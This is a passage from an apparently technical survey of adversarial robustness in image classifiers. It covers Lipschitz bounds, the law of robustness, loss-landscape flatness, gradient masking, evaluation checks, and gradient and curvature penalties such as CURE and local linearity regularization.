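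They also give a direct construction. For a given boundary between two classes, let f(x) be the distance from x to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This signed distance function has Lipschitz constant 1 however jagged the boundary is, again by the triangle inequality. The certified radius |f(x)| equals the true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Béthune and colleagues tested this by training a 1-Lipschitz network to fit the signed distance to a nearly fractal snowflake curve. Another 1-Lipschitz network reached 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 training images with random labels, which a network can only do by memorising the labels.

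These results remove one objection to smooth classifiers, but they don't establish that accuracy and robustness are compatible. If a jagged boundary passes within 0.001 of an image, that image's robustness radius is at most 0.001, whatever the Lipschitz constant. A constant of 1 doesn't itself reduce accuracy, so any loss must come from requiring large margins at that constant.

Béthune and colleagues blame the poor accuracy of many 1-Lipschitz networks on the training loss. For an example with margin m, the two-class cross-entropy is log(1 + e^−τm), where τ is a temperature parameter that most software sets to 1. Training can push this loss towards zero in an unconstrained network by enlarging the logits. The Lipschitz constraint prevents this, so training can enlarge only some of the margins.

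Suppose two 1-Lipschitz classifiers label the same ten pictures. Classifier A has a margin of 1 on nine of them and −0.2 on the tenth, which it gets wrong. Classifier B has a margin of 0.3 on all ten.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 100% |
| Average loss at τ = 1 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Average loss at τ = 20 | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| Certified accuracy at L2 budget 0.2 | 90% | 100% |
| Certified accuracy at L2 budget 0.5 | 90% | 0% |

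At τ = 1 the loss favours A, which sacrifices a picture to gain margin on the others. At τ = 20 it favours B. (With a single score, the certified radius is the margin itself.)

As the temperature τ approaches 0, training maximises the average margin, with wrong predictions counted as negative. Béthune and colleagues prove that, for some pairs of non-overlapping classes, every classifier that maximises this average has an error close to 50%. At a better temperature, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. Chiron and colleagues, who build the temperature into the Lipschitz constant L, also found that a network trained at L = 1 was much less accurate than one trained at L = 32.

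A poorly chosen loss can therefore lower accuracy more than the constraint requires. But tuning the loss only selects among possible classifiers. In the table, neither A nor B is best at both budgets, and Béthune and colleagues themselves say that accepting lower training accuracy allows greater robustness.

### From existence to training

The classifier in Yang and colleagues' existence proof uses the distance to every possible member of each class, including pictures that nobody has collected. A training set contains only some of these members. For a new picture of a cat, separation guarantees that the nearest dog is at least 0.212 away, but it doesn't guarantee that any training cat is closer than that. If the nearest training cat is 0.4 away and the nearest training dog is 0.3 away, the distance rule is still smooth, but it misclassifies the cat as a dog.

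Yang and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, their network correctly classified 99.8% of the training images, and about 93% under a ten-step PGD attack. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%, while an ordinary network had a clean test accuracy of 93.8%. The adversarially trained network therefore had enough capacity to be accurate and robust on its training images, but it generalized poorly to new ones.

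They tried to narrow the gap with dropout, which switches off random units during training. For TRADES at its strongest setting, dropout raised test accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% and barely changed clean accuracy. For plain adversarial training, it shrank the gap between training and test accuracy by about six points, but only because the network did worse on the training images. Test accuracy under attack didn't improve. The accuracies under attack are upper bounds because they come from one fairly weak attack.

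Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit faded with more examples, and on the full datasets the robust models had lower clean accuracy than the ordinary ones. We would expect this from their example with weak features, since an ordinary network needs plenty of data to exploit weak cues. The results suggest that a shortage of data isn't the whole explanation for the loss in clean accuracy, which should otherwise shrink as the training set grows. They aren't conclusive, because a dataset of 50,000 images may still be small for robust learning.

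### The law of robustness

A further possible cost is size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model which fits noisy data too closely must either be steep somewhere or have very many parameters. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of input dimensions and p the number of parameters. The labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and the noise level σ² is the average variance of the label once the input is known. If the mean squared training error is below σ² by some amount γ, then with high probability, and up to constants and logarithms,

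L ≥ (γ/σ) √(nd/p).

The theorem has three assumptions:

- Changing a parameter slightly changes the function only slightly, and no parameter is larger than a polynomial in n and d.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. This means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant is almost constant on almost all inputs. For L = 1 and d = 3,072, the standard form of the condition gives such a function less than a one-in-two-million chance of differing from its average by 0.1 or more.
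- The noise level σ² is above zero.

The proof starts with one fixed function and random labels of ±1. To fit them, the function must be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. By isoperimetry, at least one of these two sets has probability at most about e^(−d/L²), so the chance of fitting all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). For N functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most N times as large. A model with p parameters behaves like a family of about e^p functions, so a fit is very unlikely unless L² is at least about nd/p.

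CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. Ignoring constants, a model with 10 million parameters needs an L of at least √15.4, or about 3.9. With 1 billion parameters, the minimum drops to about 0.39. Bubeck and Sellke show that this dependence on size is essentially the best possible, because n(d + 1) parameters are enough to store every example and interpolate smoothly between them.

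The 3.9 can't be read as a prediction for real networks. The theorem assumes inputs scaled to a size of about 1, whereas the cube of all CIFAR-10 pictures with pixel values from 0 to 1 has a diameter of about 55. In pixel units, the minimum slope is therefore 3.9/55, or 0.07. With that slope, an input with a score of 1 would be safe within an L2 radius of 14, a hundred times the usual budget of 0.14. The constants weaken the bound further. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) states the basic law with an explicit factor of 1/512, which alone reduces 3.9 to less than 0.008.

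Real pictures also fill only a small part of the pixel cube, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing d with a smaller effective dimension. For MNIST they guess between 15 and 150, which puts nd between 1 million and 10 million. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under attack on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison between nd and these parameter counts highly speculative.

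The law shows that a model needs more parameters to be smooth if its training error is below the noise level, but it doesn't imply that smoothness lowers test accuracy. Pushing the error that low means memorising noise, which doesn't help on new data, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law's conclusion can be avoided by stopping training at the noise level. If the classes are separated in the way Yang and colleagues assume, each input has only one possible label, so the noise level σ² is zero and the law doesn't apply.

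### Linking the law to test robustness

The law relates training error to slope. Bubeck and Sellke left open how both relate to robustness on new inputs, a question that *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses. The paper first derives a lower bound on the gap between test and training error under attack. If an attacker can move an input by at most ρ, the output of an L-Lipschitz model moves by at most Lρ, so the mean squared error under attack on the training set is at most (√(clean training error) + Lρ)². On new data, this error is at least the noise variance σ², because no model can predict noise. The gap is therefore at least σ² − (√(clean training error) + Lρ)².

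With σ² = 0.10, a clean training error of 0.01 and Lρ = 0.1, the training error under attack is at most 0.04, so the gap is at least 0.06. A smooth model that has memorised noise will always look more robust on its training data than it is on new data. Lowering L makes the guaranteed gap larger, because the upper limit on training error under attack falls while the lower limit on new-data error stays the same.

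More and colleagues then ask how large L must be for such a gap to occur. Considering all L-Lipschitz functions together, they find that the minimum L grows like n^(1/d), the same order that *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found without assuming isoperimetry. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 50,000^(1/3,072), or 1.004, so in high dimensions adding data hardly raises the minimum. When they consider only functions with a small error under attack, the minimum also depends on ρ and falls as ρ grows.

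The restricted result applies only if a term proportional to n^(−1/d) is smaller than the amount by which the model's error falls below the noise level, which is at most 1. For CIFAR-10, n^(−1/d) is 0.996, and reducing it to 0.1 would take 10^3,072 examples. Unless the term's constant is small, the result doesn't apply at the full pixel dimension, though it could apply to data with a low effective dimension. The result also doesn't involve the number of parameters, and it covers squared error rather than the cross-entropy that classifiers usually use. More and colleagues leave experiments to future work.

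## Whether smoother trained models are more robust

The theorems so far concern which classifiers can exist. Among networks that people have trained, whether the robust ones are smoother than the fragile ones depends on how one measures smoothness. Robust networks have a flatter loss around test inputs, but their layers often have larger norms than those of ordinary networks, and their loss can look rougher as a function of the weights.

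### The loss around test inputs

The most direct measure is how far the loss can rise near a test picture. Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. They used PGD adversarial training with budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. They then attacked every test picture within a smaller L∞ budget and averaged the rises in loss:

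| Training budget | CIFAR-10, attack at 1/255 | CIFAR-10, attack at 4/255 | CIFAR-100, attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.027 | 0.134 | 0.187 |
| 8/255 | 0.024 | 0.101 | 0.156 |
| 16/255 | 0.022 | 0.089 | 0.136 |

The 0.134 is an average over 10,000 test pictures. Individual pictures vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.249, but the standard error of the average is only about 0.0025, so the choice of test pictures doesn't explain the decrease. A more serious problem is that this measure of smoothness, like an attack, searches for the largest rise in loss within a budget. It is therefore close to a measure of robustness, and some link between the two follows from how smoothness is measured.

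The measure also depends on the size of the logits, although robustness doesn't. For a two-class network with a margin of 5 on some picture, multiplying or dividing the logits by 10 changes the rise in loss as follows:

| Logits | Attack lowers the original margin from 5 to 4 | Attack lowers it from 5 to −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Divided by 10 | 0.039 | 0.5 |
| Original | 0.011 | 5 |
| Multiplied by 10 | about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 50 |

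Smaller logits reduce the measured rise in loss where the attack succeeds and increase it where the attack fails. Wen and colleagues also found that stronger adversarial training pushes the margins of test images towards zero, so part of the flattening may come from lower confidence. Lower confidence can't explain all of it, because accuracy under attack also rose with the training budget, and shrinking the logits doesn't make a network more robust. Clean accuracy fell because more test images ended up just on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

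Yang and colleagues compared the smoothness of networks trained with different methods, measured by their local Lipschitz constants. Adversarial training, TRADES and robust self-training (which adds unlabelled images) produced the smoothest networks, which were also the most robust. Adding dropout to TRADES raised accuracy under attack and made the networks smoother around test images, without lowering clean accuracy.

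Smoothness and robustness can also increase together within one training run. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) tracks a network with four layers of 200 units, trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. It measures local complexity, which is roughly how densely the borders between the network's linear pieces lie near the data. Late in training, local complexity and the total variation of the network's output both fell, while robustness rose. But many other things also change during training, so the smoothness may not have caused the robustness, and this is one very small network.

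### Layer norms

When layers were measured separately in one study, however, those of robust networks had norms about as large as those of ordinary networks, or larger. In *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, Liang and Huang (2020) trained four architectures on CIFAR-10, each with ordinary training and with three kinds of adversarial training. They tested robustness with AutoAttack at 8/255 and computed each layer's L∞ norm, which is the largest factor by which the layer can increase the L∞ size of a change to its input. The difference in norms was clearest for ResNet-18 and SENet-18.

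This doesn't show that the robust networks are steeper near the data. The usual argument against large norms is that large layer norms imply a large global Lipschitz constant, which implies a large local constant near the data, which leads to changed labels. Liang and Huang prove that the first two steps can fail. The first can fail because layers can cancel each other, as in the earlier table of layer products. In their example, every layer norm can be arbitrarily large while the network's Lipschitz constant is 0. The second fails for the steep classifier described earlier, whose slope is large only in a narrow transition far from the data.

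Layer norms are even less informative in ResNets and similar networks, which normally apply batch normalization after each convolution. Batch normalization rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size, so multiplying the convolution's weights by 10 multiplies its norm by 10 but leaves the network's output practically unchanged.

Wen and colleagues measured each layer's singular values, the factors by which it stretches changes in different directions. In a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, raising the adversarial training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 narrowed the spread of these factors in about 41 layers and widened it in 14. This result is compatible with Liang and Huang's because a narrower spread doesn't require a smaller maximum, and both of Wen and colleagues' networks were adversarially trained.

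Liang and Huang also reduced the layer norms directly during ordinary training. An ordinary ResNet-18 had 37.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at the very small budget of 1/255. Clipping the singular values at 1.5 raised this to 43.2%, but clipping them at 0.5 lowered it to 35.2%, and the strongest penalty on the L∞ norm lowered it to 20.0%. At 4/255 and above, accuracy was nearly zero for all the networks regularised this way. Reducing the norms sometimes helped a little, but far less than adversarial training did.

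### Robust labels and robust explanations

A network can be smooth in one output and rough in another. Some attacks keep the predicted label the same but change the explanation, a saliency map that marks the pixels that led to the prediction. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, tested whether networks with robust labels also have robust explanations. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with seven different weights on the TRADES smoothness term, from 0 to 10. Over that range, accuracy under PGD attack rose from 0% to 34.87%.

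Their attack on explanations changes one picture so that its map resembles the map of another. A large difference between the two maps after the attack normally counts as robustness. This difference rose from 6.2 to 11.6 (in units of 10⁻⁷) between the lowest and highest weights, but the difference before the attack also rose, from 10.4 to 18.6. The attack removed 40% of the difference in the ordinary network and 38% in the most robust one, so robustness barely improved.

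Chen and colleagues also plotted this explanation loss over the input and saw no difference in flatness between the networks. When they trained networks to have a flatter explanation loss, the explanations became easier to manipulate and the labels stayed as robust as before. Their plots follow random noise, which poorly indicates how the loss changes in the worst direction. Still, the experiment is a reason to distinguish between the input landscapes of different losses. The simplest saliency map is the input gradient, and its stability depends on curvature, so even a network with a gentle slope can have an unstable map.

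### Flatness over the weights

Some of the evidence cited against smoothness concerns the weight landscape rather than the input landscape. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries*, Prabhu, Xu and colleagues (2019) expected adversarial training to flatten the loss and found the opposite. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned three copies on a mix of clean and adversarial images, each with a different attack. When they plotted the loss over the weights, the original network had the smoothest surface and the FGSM-trained copy had the roughest.

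These plots don't show how smooth the loss is over the input. They are only two-dimensional slices, and Prabhu and colleagues compared them by eye. The attacked images were a fixed set, whereas adversarial training normally generates new ones at every step. Prabhu and colleagues warn that continuing to train a finished network may give a different landscape than training from scratch.

The two landscapes are connected, though. Ma and Ying showed in 2021 how flatness over the weights can limit the slope over the input. The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W, so both affect the rest of the network only through the product Wx. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to Wx. The input gradient is then Wᵀg, and the gradient with respect to W is gxᵀ, which has size ‖g‖‖x‖. It follows that

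‖input gradient‖ ≤ ‖W‖ × ‖gradient over W‖ / ‖x‖.

If ‖W‖ is 2, ‖x‖ is 20 and the gradient over W has size 10, the input slope at x is at most 1. For squared error and a perfect fit to the training data, the curvature of the loss over W comes entirely from products of these gradients, so they are small at a flat minimum. The bound needs the factor ‖W‖ because multiplying W by 10 and dividing the next layer by 10 makes the gradient over W ten times smaller without changing the input slope. The bound also holds only at the training inputs, and a network can be steep a short distance away.

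Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method from 2020, aims for flat minima. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This resembles adversarial training, except that SAM perturbs the weights instead of the input image. Walter and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAM raised robustness without any adversarial examples, as one would expect from Ma and Ying's inequality, but they conclude that optimising for flatness has not been enough for strong robustness.

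Flatness over the weights has a clearer role within adversarial training. During this training, the loss under attack keeps falling on training images but eventually rises on test images, a problem known as robust overfitting. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) examines whether networks that avoid this problem have a flatter loss landscape over the weights. The loss measured in the study already includes an attack on the input, so the study doesn't test whether flatness of the loss without an attack makes a network robust.

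### A guarantee from the last layer's flatness

Walter and colleagues tried to turn flatness over the last layer's weights into a guarantee for the input:

1. Let φ(x) be the features that enter the last layer, with length at least r, and let the network up to that point be L-Lipschitz. An input change of size δ moves the features by at most Lδ, which is at most a fraction Lδ/r of their length.
2. A change in the last layer's weights of the same relative size would have the same effect on the logits.
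3. The change in loss is therefore a slope term plus a curvature term plus a remainder, all over the weights. A bound on the third derivatives limits the remainder.

They drop the slope term, on the assumption that training has reached a minimum, and obtain

rise in loss ≤ δ²L²κ / (2r²) + δ³L⁶km / (24r³).

Here κ is the sharpness measure, the last layer's curvature multiplied by that layer's squared weight norm, k is the number of classes and m is the number of features. Even at κ = 0, the second term limits the guarantee. With L = r = 1, 10 classes, 512 features and an allowed rise of 0.1, the radius can't exceed about 0.08 for inputs of length at most 1. Raising L to 10 lowers this limit to about 0.0008. Flatness over the weights therefore guarantees little robustness unless the features are also smooth over the input.

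The slope term doesn't vanish in practice either. Opazo, whose counterexample came up earlier, tested five ResNets on 2,048 CIFAR-10 test pictures, moving the features by 0.1% of their length in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The missing slope term was typically 10.6 times as large as the curvature term, and the actual rise in loss exceeded the curvature term in every case. Opazo's corrected bound keeps the slope:

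rise in loss ≤ ‖d‖‖g‖ + D²‖d‖² / 8,

where d is the change in the features, g is now the gradient of the loss over the features, and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. The corrected bound holds for every d and needs no flat minimum, but a guarantee for the picture still requires a Lipschitz bound on the feature extractor. It is tight for tiny changes and loose for larger ones: for a change of 1% of the features' length, it was typically 38 times the actual rise.

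Opazo also shows that κ can differ between models that compute the same function. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class shifts all logits equally, so no probability changes, but κ can grow without limit. In one test, such a shift multiplied the curvature term by 100 and changed the probabilities by less than 10⁻¹³.

κ depends on confidence through the factor Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), where pⱼ is the probability the model gives to class j. This factor goes to zero as one probability approaches 1. In ten-step PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, κ rose as the image approached the decision boundary, peaked after about three steps, and then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) calls these flat regions, where the model is confidently wrong, "uncanny valleys".

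They also found such valleys in adversarially trained networks, but further from the original input. For networks trained with budgets of 6/255 or more, a 20-step attack at 12/255 ended in sharp regions, but a 50-step attack at 24/255 reached flat ones.

In another experiment, Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer's weights of a trained ResNet-18 by factors from 0.25 to 50. The larger the factor, the less the loss rose along the path of a mild attack. At a factor of 50, the loss stayed almost constant for most of the path and then rose sharply. They interpret the flat stretch as local robustness that isn't enough to keep the label from changing. But the scaling only rescales the logits, so it greatly changes flatness without changing robustness.

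### Gradient masking

An attack that follows the gradient of the loss can nevertheless give very different results on such versions. Suppose that the input is a single number, the data point is x = 0, and the margin is

m(x) = 2000 × (0.1 − x).

| x | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| 0.09 | 20 | about 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.11 | −20 | 20 |

At x = 0, the gradient of the loss is about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁴, which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. The sign of the gradient is then 0, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged. An evaluation with FGSM at ε = 0.11 would count this input as robust, although x = 0.11 gives the wrong class.

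Dividing the margin by 2,000 gives m(x) = 0.1 − x, which makes the same predictions. The gradient of the loss at x = 0 now has size 0.475, and FGSM reaches x = 0.11 in one step. The first version was no more robust, but its loss was saturated, so the vanishing gradient gave the attack no direction.

The curvature of the loss at a data point shrinks as the model becomes more confident, just as the slope does, so measuring the curvature there wouldn't reveal the problem.

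An attacker can get around saturation by following the margin, whose slope here is −2,000 everywhere. This doesn't work on the steep classifier from earlier, because its margin is constant near the data. Against such a model, the attacker has to try points further away, for instance by starting from random points or searching without gradients.

Training can unintentionally cause gradient masking. A network trained only on FGSM examples can lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by making its gradient misleading, which Wen and colleagues cite as a reason to train with PGD. In Prabhu and colleagues' results, an FGSM-trained network kept 75.23% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255, but only 12.11% under PGD with a stated radius of 1/255. Every change within 1/255 is also within 8/255, so the network's true robust accuracy at 8/255 can't be higher than 12.11%.

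### Failed defences and the checks now expected

Several well-known defences relied on masking. Defensive distillation, from 2016, divided the logits by a large temperature during training and removed the division afterwards. This made the logits very large at test time, so the loss saturated, much as in the example above. Carlini and Wagner defeated it in 2017 with attacks that used the logits directly. Logit pairing, from 2018, penalised differences between the logits of a clean image and its attacked copy. It seemed to make ImageNet models much more robust, until other researchers ran PGD for many more steps and accuracy under attack fell close to zero.

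Other defences add noise or random transformations to the input, so the gradient changes at every query. Suppose the true average slope for some pixel is 1 and single draws vary around it with a standard deviation of 10. The sign of one draw is right only 54% of the time, so the steps of a standard attack are nearly random. Averaging 400 draws reduces the standard deviation to 0.5, and the sign of the average is right 98% of the time. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used such averages in 2018, along with other techniques, to break most of a group of recently published defences.

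Because of these failures, reviewers now expect an evaluation to include most of the following:

- An attack with many small steps should do at least as much damage as a one-step attack.
- Accuracy under attack should fall to zero, or to guessing, when the budget is large enough to turn any picture into any other.
- Adding steps and random starts should eventually stop lowering accuracy.
- Attacks without gradients, and adversarial examples made for another network, should do no better than attacks with gradients.
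- At least one attack should use the margin or another objective that doesn't saturate.
- Somebody should design an attack for the particular defence, knowing how it works.

AutoAttack covers part of this list, but it can't replace the last item. Failing one of these checks is strong evidence of masking, but a model that passes them all may still be vulnerable to a better attack.

A randomized defence needs further checks. Evaluators should average the attack's gradients over enough random draws that adding more no longer strengthens the attack, repeat the evaluation with fresh noise, and state how many tries the attacker gets. If a network classifies an attacked picture correctly in 60% of runs, an attacker with ten independent tries succeeds at least once 99.4% of the time. A defence that takes a majority vote over many draws is harder to beat by repeated tries, and the attack should then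 target the vote.

### Limits of correlation across models

Gradient masking can also produce a false correlation between smoothness and robustness. Researchers usually estimate a local Lipschitz constant by searching for the steepest change near an input, and this search often follows gradients, as attacks do. If a network's gradients are misleading, the search underestimates the constant and the attack misses adversarial examples. The network then looks both smooth and robust when it may be neither, so estimates of the constant need the same checks as attacks.

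A correlation can also come entirely from differences between training methods. Suppose ten ordinary networks have local constants near 400 and no accuracy under attack, while ten adversarially trained ones have constants near 20 and 45% accuracy. The correlation across all 20 is almost perfect, yet within each group the smoother networks may be no more robust than the others. Adversarial training also changes the margins and the features a network relies on, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these changes protects the predictions.

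Experiments that alter one quantity directly are more informative. Rescaling the logits changes the flatness of the loss without changing robustness, and shrinking the layer norms has small and inconsistent effects. Loss flatness and layer norms are therefore poor targets for a defence. The ratio of margin to local slope is a better target because a large enough ratio provably protects a prediction. To measure how much robustness a larger ratio adds at the usual perturbation budgets, researchers have to train networks that differ only in a penalty on slope or curvature.

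## Training experiments that penalise slope and curvature

A smoothness penalty is an extra term in the training loss that grows with the slope or curvature of the loss around each training image. If a network becomes harder to attack when only this penalty is added, smoothness is the likely cause, but few experiments leave the rest of the training unchanged. The experiments also need strong attacks, because a penalty on gradients can easily produce gradient masking.

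### Penalties on the input gradient

The usual penalty is the squared size of the input gradient. Training then minimises

average over (x, y) of [ loss(x, y) + (λ/2) ‖∇ₓ loss(x, y)‖² ],

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. As in the earlier guarantees, the right norm depends on the attack: the L2 norm for an L2 budget, and the sum of absolute values, or L1 norm, for an L∞ budget.

Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, penalised the squared size of the loss's input gradient two decades before Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples. They wanted better accuracy on new data, and reasoned that small changes to an input shouldn't change the output. In double backpropagation, a first backward pass computes the input gradient, and a second goes back through that calculation to differentiate the penalty with respect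 to each weight. With a single weight w and the loss ½(wx − y)², the first pass gives w(wx − y), and the second differentiates the square of this expression with respect to w.

*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) used the input-gradient penalty as a defence against attacks. The hypothesis, as stated in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), was that smoother input gradients with fewer extreme values would make a network both easier to interpret and harder to fool. The penalised networks resisted adversarial examples made for other networks, but this is a weak test because an attacker who can use the target network's own gradients usually does more damage.

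Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, tested the penalty more severely and gave a reason for squaring the gradient. Suppose an attacker has no fixed budget but pays s²/(2c) for a change of length s. If the gradient has length ‖g‖ and the curvature never exceeds β, the loss rises by at most s‖g‖ + ½βs². Subtracting the cost and choosing the best s gives the attacker at most

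c‖g‖² / (2(1 − cβ)), provided that cβ < 1.

Minimising the penalised loss with λ = c/(1 − cβ) therefore minimises an upper limit on what the attacker can achieve. For c = 0.1, λ must be 0.11 when β is 1 and 0.2 when β is 5. The limit no longer exists once β reaches 10, so this argument justifies the slope penalty only where curvature is already low.

Finlay and Oberman found double backpropagation too slow for large networks, so they estimated the slope from a finite difference:

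‖∇ₓ loss(x)‖ ≈ (loss(x + hd) − loss(x)) / h,

where d is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the gradient and h is 0.01. Training treats d as fixed, so ordinary backpropagation is enough. The quotient is an average slope over a short step, which means that curvature enters it too. If the loss rises by 0.5t + 50t² at distance t, the slope at x is 0.5 but the quotient is 1. The method therefore doesn't isolate slope from curvature, although it does leave the training images unchanged apart from that tiny step.

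On CIFAR-10 they attacked 1,000 test images with four methods, one of them gradient-free, and kept the smallest successful change for each image. These are the resulting accuracies in per cent under L∞ budgets:

| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 29.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6 | 75.1 | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0 | 81.5 | 41.3 | 5.2 |
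| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8 | 83.2 | 46.1 | 10.8 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 54.0 | 12.1 |

The penalty clearly works, but Finlay and Oberman are generous in calling it competitive. They put the advantage of adversarial training at about five points for both budgets, but against the better adversarially trained network, the gap is 1.7 points at 2/255 and 12.7 at 8/255. The network trained adversarially at 2/255 also beats the more strongly penalised one in all three accuracy columns, so the penalty's only advantage over it is shorter training time.

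They also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They counted a prediction as correct if the true class was among the network's top five. By this lenient measure, the penalty raised accuracy at 2/255 from 9.8% to 47.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.1% to 89.7%. At 8/255, the penalised network's accuracy was 4.1%. They had no adversarially trained ImageNet network to compare it with.

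### CURE and the curvature of the loss

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that a few epochs of adversarial training made the eigenvalues of the input Hessian far smaller. They wanted to know whether this drop in curvature makes the network robust or merely accompanies something else that does, so they built a penalty that lowers curvature without training on attacked images.

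Their theory solves the second-order bound from earlier for the distance. If the loss near x is exactly quadratic and can rise by r before the label changes, the nearest adversarial example is at least

(‖g‖/β) (√(1 + 2βr/‖g‖²) − 1)

away. For a slope of 1 and r = 1, that distance is 1 when the curvature β is close to zero, 0.5 when it is 4, and 0.2 when it is 40.

The Hessian of a CIFAR-10 picture has more than nine million entries, so curvature regularization (CURE) penalises the curvature in a single direction:

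‖∇ₓ loss(x + hz) − ∇ₓ loss(x)‖².

Here z is a vector of length 1 along the sign of the gradient, the direction of an FGSM step. The penalty is small when the gradient hardly changes over the step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose this direction because the gradient tends to point along the direction of strongest curvature, the top eigenvector of the Hessian. The cosine between the gradient and this eigenvector averaged 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

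They applied CURE to already trained networks for 20 epochs and attacked them with 20-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide ResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

On SVHN at 12/255, CURE reached 28.4% accuracy under a ten-step attack, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training. Raising the number of PGD steps to 100 lowered the Wide ResNet's accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack lowered it less than PGD did, so gradient masking doesn't explain the result. Another group later tested a published CURE network under a stronger attack, and its accuracy fell from 80.8% on clean inputs to 37.6%.

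Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that lower curvature drives the success of adversarial training. Their curvature penalty, CURE, recovers 83% to 90% of adversarial training's robust accuracy. But the penalty doesn't isolate curvature as well as its formula suggests, because the slope and curvature of the cross-entropy loss are linked. If the margin m changes at a steady rate along some direction, the loss log(1 + e^−m) still curves along that direction unless the network is very confident, and it curves more when the margin changes faster. Training can therefore lower the curvature by making the margin less steep.

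Random noise is another, indirect way to penalise curvature. Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2024), in *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection*, prove, assuming that the loss is locally quadratic, that if noise rarely moves a network's last-layer features far, then the squared Hessian eigenvalues add up to at most

(8/σ⁴) (ηw²r² + 4(1 − η)K²).

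The noise has standard deviation σ, η is the chance that the features stay within distance r, w is the largest weight vector of any class, and K is the largest possible logit. The guarantee is weak at small noise levels. With σ = 0.1, η = 0.99 and K = 10, the second term alone allows an eigenvalue of more than 500. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' finding that training on random noise barely helped against FGSM. Nguyen and colleagues' method also pulls the features of each class together and pushes them away from the decision boundaries, so any gain from it can't be attributed to smoothness alone.

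### Local linearity

Adversarial training is expensive because every training step contains an attack, and shortening the attack can ruin the result. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with PGD attacks of different lengths and measured how far the loss strays from a straight-line prediction:

γ = max over allowed δ of | loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − δ·∇ₓ loss(x) |.

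Networks trained with one or two attack steps had a γ of around 10 and 0% accuracy under a strong attack at 8/255. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%. Training on short attacks had produced a jagged loss surface on which short attacks fail.

Local linearity regularization (LLR) directly penalises γ, the largest error in the straight-line prediction of the loss within the budget. It searches for the δ that gives this error, then adds penalties to the training loss for the error and for |δ·∇ₓ loss(x)|, the change that the slope predicts. Together they limit the damage of any attack within the budget, since the loss can't change by more than the predicted change plus γ.

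A small γ also means that a weak attack such as FGSM gives a good estimate of the worst-case loss. The FGSM step raises the loss by at least ε‖g‖₁ − γ, and no attack within the budget can raise it by more than ε‖g‖₁ + γ, so the step comes within 2γ of the worst case. For γ = 0.1 the gap is at most 0.2, but for γ = 10 the bound is 20, which is too loose to be useful.

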